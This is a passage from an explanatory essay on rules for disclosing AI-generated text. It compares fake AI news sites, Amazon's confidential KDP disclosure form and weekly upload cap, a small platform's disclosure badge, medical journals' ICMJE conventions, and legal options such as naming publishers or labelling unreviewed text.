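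According to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, NewsGuard lists a site only if there is strong evidence, such as chatbot error messages left in articles, that it publishes AI content without significant human oversight. The site must also appear to be written by humans and fail to disclose its AI use clearly. Because the list excludes sites that clearly disclose their AI use, the number of listed sites can't be used to work out how many AI news sites make such disclosures.

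Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French site Next, had found about 75 fake AI news sites by May 2024 and 1,000 by February 2025. His count was 4,000 in July 2025, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), and a year later it was 15,000 in French alone. Some of this growth must come from looking harder. He checks how much each author publishes, whether the author exists, who owns the site and which other sites share its advertising account. He doesn't use AI detectors, because he thinks they make too many errors.

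GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) found that 232 of the most widely recommended AI-generated news sites reached 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40 per cent of the French population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. More than 60 per cent of the traffic came from Google, and visitors looked at a third as many pages as visitors to traditional media. Someone who arrives from Google, reads one article and leaves will not see an AI policy on another page, so only a label on the article itself is likely to reach her.

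None of the sites on Manach's list disclosed their use of AI, according to Jordaan. That was a few weeks before the EU's disclosure duty began, so it doesn't show that the law has failed. His ownership figures are encouraging for enforcement, because fewer than 300 operators, most of them individuals or very small firms, launched more than three-quarters of the sites. An authority could cover most of the list by investigating a few hundred operators rather than 15,000 separate publishers.

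A site can also keep its name after losing its newsroom. Brown Brothers Media buys established publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting, then fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month, some credited to invented writers. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. Readers may still trust these sites because of reporters who have left. A law that relies on a publisher's existing procedures therefore has to take account of who works there now.

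*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company stopped publishing in September, at least temporarily, after the investigation. Two reporters brought this about without the help of a label.

### Amazon asks authors but doesn't tell readers

Self-published authors rarely have an editor, but a shop can still refuse to sell their books. Amazon requires authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to report AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish.

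Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* define text as AI-generated if an AI tool created the wording, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI only to brainstorm or to refine their work needn't report it. For people without editors, this is a better trigger than "substantially composed", because an author knows whether she or the chatbot wrote the first version. A doctor who has a chatbot draft a health book and then corrects every page must tell Amazon, but under the EU's exemption she needn't tell her European readers.

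The first version of Amazon's rule, which Publishers Weekly quoted in 2023, also told authors that they were "required to review and edit any AI tool outputs". The current page doesn't include that sentence. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, compares the current page with 94 archived copies going back to 20 September 2023 and finds the AI section unchanged, so Amazon must have dropped the sentence by that date. Authors must still make sure that their books follow Amazon's guidelines, but that is a much vaguer requirement than reviewing and editing AI output.

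Amazon doesn't show buyers what authors disclose to it about AI-generated content. In *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, welcomed the disclosure rule but noted that Amazon had not agreed to the Guild's request to show the information on book listings. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, a guide from another software vendor, says that listings still don't show it and that disclosure does not affect royalties or search rankings.

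Confidential disclosure gives authors less reason to lie, because they lose nothing by admitting AI use, whereas a newspaper that labels its articles loses a little trust. But outsiders can't tell whether authors are honest. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the prose as AI-generated in 2,880 of them (20 per cent), and more than 90 per cent in nearly 1,000. Only Amazon knows how many of those authors reported using AI.

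Amazon's form does not replace a legal label for European readers. An author whose health book was not reviewed would have to put a label in the book or its description herself. If she prints it only on the first page, a buyer who hasn't read a sample won't see it until after paying.

MyBibliotheca, a small book platform, has gone further than Amazon. Its *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes an "AI disclosed" badge that readers see on the cover, with a list of uses such as writing, translation or cover art. The platform tells readers that the author reported this and that nobody has verified it, which newsrooms seldom do in their own notes. However, the badge looks the same whether AI was used for the cover or the text, so readers have to hover, tap or open the book's page to find out which.

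Amazon now limits authors to two new titles per format a week, a rule that doesn't depend on their honesty. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, describes it as a response to a flood of AI-generated books. Few people can write more than 100 books a year without AI, so the limit hardly affects human authors. A similar cap on websites would raise press freedom problems, but a platform such as Google Discover could use publishing speed as one reason not to recommend a site.

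### The medical journals' model

Medical journals have a stricter convention than newsrooms. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations have covered AI since 2023. Authors should disclose at submission whether they used AI and describe how, in the cover letter and in the article. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and use in data analysis or figures in the methods section. A chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work, so the human authors are responsible for all of it and should carefully review what the AI produced.

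Under this model, authors must review the AI's output and still disclose that they used it, as the Swiss Press Council also expects of journalists. The disclosure tells readers what the AI did, whereas CNET's "assisted by an AI engine" told them only that one was used. An editor also sees the disclosure before publication, when she can still ask questions or reject the article.

A law could copy the newsroom distinction between using AI for writing and using it for analysis. A company that used AI to calculate its emissions should arguably tell readers, even if a person wrote every word of the report, because a mistake in the numbers matters more than who wrote the text. The EU's rule on text doesn't require this disclosure.

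The rest is harder to copy. Doctors read journals for their work and know where to find the acknowledgements, whereas a casual reader of a health website won't look for a disclosure at the end. A journal can also retract an article, and a researcher caught hiding something may get into trouble with her university, but an anonymous website owner has no editor or employer to answer to. Even journals rely mainly on authors to report AI use honestly, because a reviewer who knows the subject may still not recognise a chatbot's prose.

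Amazon could adopt more of this model than it has. It already asks whether a book contains AI-generated text before the book goes on sale, and it threatens to remove books that break its rules, so it would only have to publish the answer.

### A name, a list of checks or a warning

A law could require every publisher to name who is responsible for a text, instead of copying the newsroom's AI note. This would serve the byline's original purpose without requiring anyone to define or detect AI use. The EU already expects this of publishers that claim the exemption. Manach checks the publisher's name in a site's legal notice, so the information is useful even if ordinary readers never look at it.

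People with something to hide will give a false name or none, as the unidentified owners of Huo's fake local news sites did. Any rule has this problem, though, since they would ignore a duty to label AI text too. A name also doesn't guarantee that anyone edits the text. Dupré and Christian link to a 2025 announcement that made Justin Brown, a co-founder of Brown Brothers Media, editor-in-chief of a site the company had just bought. The most serious objection is that a naming duty would harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers and critics of violent governments. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). A duty limited to companies that sell advertising would avoid much of this harm and still cover most of the sites on Manach's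 list, which exist to make money.

Publishers could instead state what they checked, which would be a good rule for a newspaper to adopt but a poor legal requirement for everyone else. CNET might have written: "An editor compared the savings rates with the banks' websites. Nobody recalculated the examples." That would have been much more useful to readers than "fact-checked", because they would have known which part to doubt. Outsiders could also have tested it. But if the law required such statements, a site that publishes thousands of articles a day could have its chatbot write a different and convincing list of checks for each one, and readers would then trust the articles more than if the law had required nothing. Honest publishers would spend time on accurate lists that many readers would skip.

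The last option is to label only unreviewed text, as the EU more or less does, and to say on the label that nobody reviewed it. This would give readers the fact most relevant to accuracy.

Its main weakness is that it relies on careless publishers to admit their carelessness, while readers begin to assume that everyone else's unlabelled text has been checked. In the earlier example, editors had not checked 300 of 1,000 AI-generated articles. If publishers honestly label half of those, 150 of the remaining 850 articles are still unchecked. A reader who avoids the labelled ones reduces her chance of reading an unchecked article from 30 to 18 per cent, but if she assumes that every unlabelled article has been checked, she will be wrong about that 18 per cent.
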